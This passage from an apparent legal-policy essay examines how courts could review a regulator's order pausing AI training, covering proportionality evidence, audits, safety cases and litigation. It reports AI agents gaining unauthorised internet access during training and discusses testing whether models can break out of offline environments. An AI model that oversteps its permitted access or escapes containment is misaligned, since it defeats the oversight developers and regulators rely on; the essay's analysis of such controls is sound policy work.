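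Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer. Whoever wins, the litigation shows that a developer's rights can help protect a safety limit, though another developer could use the same rights to resist one.

### A regulator orders a pause

Suppose a European country gives a regulator the power to pause AI training. During one company's training run, an agent gains internet access it should not have. The regulator orders a 30-day pause, which it may renew until the company has fixed the security gap, and the company sues.

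| Question | Evidence the court needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | The statute, and published criteria for starting, renewing and ending a pause | The regulator |
| Legitimate aim | The reasons officials gave at the time, including in internal messages | The regulator |
| Suitability | Logs of the incident, and a plan for what the company will repair | Mostly the company |
| Necessity | Tests of milder measures, such as training without an internet connection | Mostly the company |
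| Fair balance | The cost of the delay, and the size and likelihood of the harm | The company knows the cost; nobody knows the likelihood |

The legality requirement should be manageable, because developers already write criteria of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. A company would struggle to call a statutory threshold unforeseeable if it uses much the same one itself. But a power to pause any model that officials consider too dangerous would leave them too much discretion, as the open-ended watchlist category did in the South Wales case.

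Protecting the public from cyberattacks is plainly a legitimate aim. If the company suspects that officials want to punish it, it can compare the reasons they give with their conduct, as Anthropic did.

A pause is suitable in the sense that an agent cannot attack anyone while it is not running. Whether the next run is safer depends on what the developer fixes during the pause. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and announced better controls on 18 August, but another agent gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September, and the company paused again. A court should therefore ask what the developer will do during the pause and how anyone will check the result.

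OpenAI's second pause is good evidence that such an order is feasible. The company resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other businesses kept running throughout, and that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after incidents of its own. So the developer in the example could hardly claim that a short pause is technically impossible or would cut off its customers. OpenAI's pause doesn't show whether the developer could bear a six-month one. OpenAI also kept control over when to restart, which a regulator's order would take away.

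On necessity, the company will probably propose to continue training offline, as OpenAI did after its pause. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The regulator can answer that the company must first show that the offline environment is closed.

Tests can only partly show that the new environment would contain the model. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to break out and always fail. If the attempts are independent, the court can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would succeed. If the training run involves 100,000 similar tasks, that rate would still allow up to 100 escapes. The model may also become better at escaping as training continues. The company could strengthen its case by doing more of this work in advance. *A Frontier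 AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends managing risks before the final training run to reduce the burden. A company that waited until an incident has a weaker complaint about the cost of stopping.

Fair balance is the hardest stage. Suppose the pause costs 2 million euros a day, or 60 million in total, and a serious attack would cause 6 billion euros of damage. On money alone, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. The regulator might estimate a reduction of two points and the company a tenth of a point, and the judge would have no set of past cases from which to tell who is right.

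European courts have upheld restrictions under this kind of uncertainty. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make human infections harder to treat. The court upheld the ban even though scientists had not yet proved the danger. It also said that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. A documented escape would meet that standard much more easily than a theoretical argument about what a future model might do.

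The judge must also consider that rivals will keep training, so an order against one company may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, but that agreement may be difficult. The regulator can reduce this problem by applying the same criteria to every developer in the country, but it can't reach those abroad.

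The timing would favour the regulator. Anthropic waited 28 days for the Washington court to refuse its emergency request, and got a judgment 200 days after filing its case. If an emergency ruling took as long in the example, the company would learn whether it could resume training just before its 30 days ran out. The court could usefully focus on renewals and demand stronger evidence for each one. A short pause after a recorded incident would then probably survive review, but an indefinite pause based on forecasts would be much harder to defend.

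### Would audits supply what courts lack?

Some of the missing evidence could come from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system of safeguards running from training to release.

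A safety case would help a judge because it divides a vague assurance into claims that an expert can challenge separately. For example, one claim might be that no agent can reach the internet, and another that staff will notice within minutes if one does. An expert could use the company's own logs to disprove the second claim. But the company writes the safety case, so somebody independent has to check it.

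An Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. These laws would give courts a dated record from before the lawsuit and findings from someone other than the parties, both of which claimants could rarely obtain themselves.

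In the pause example, incident reports would help show whether earlier repairs had worked. An auditor with enough access could confirm that the offline environment matched the company's description. The audit would be much less useful if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own safety framework, because a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. A yearly audit may also cover a model the company has since replaced.

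A thorough audit could establish that a company keeps its promises, and perhaps that a particular safeguard failed in four tests out of 100. But the largest gap would remain, because a judge could not learn from the audit how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. The audit also would not compare a pause with milder measures unless somebody had asked the auditor to.

### How much could lawsuits achieve?

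The strongest argument for litigation is that it can force powerful organisations to produce evidence. In California, the government abandoned the main part of its risk assessment once required to defend it, and the judge did not need to understand Claude's weights to see the problem. Attorneys general can demand internal records without waiting for Congress. Lawsuits can also change conduct before anyone wins, as the pressure on Schufa probably did.

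However, litigation usually follows harm, and some of the feared harms could be irreversible. The climate rulings came after years of research had supplied a target, and they don't bind any of the countries where the leading developers are based. Developers also have more money and often better standing to sue than the public, so courts may remove safety rules more often than they impose them. Judges who defer to the government on national security may do so whether it wants to restrict a model or lift restrictions on it.

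The objections are strongest when the court itself would have to decide how dangerous advanced AI is, and much weaker when a legislature has already turned that judgement into specific duties. For example, if a statute requires a developer to stop an agent within one minute of detecting unauthorised internet access, the judge needs only a reliable log to tell whether the developer complied.
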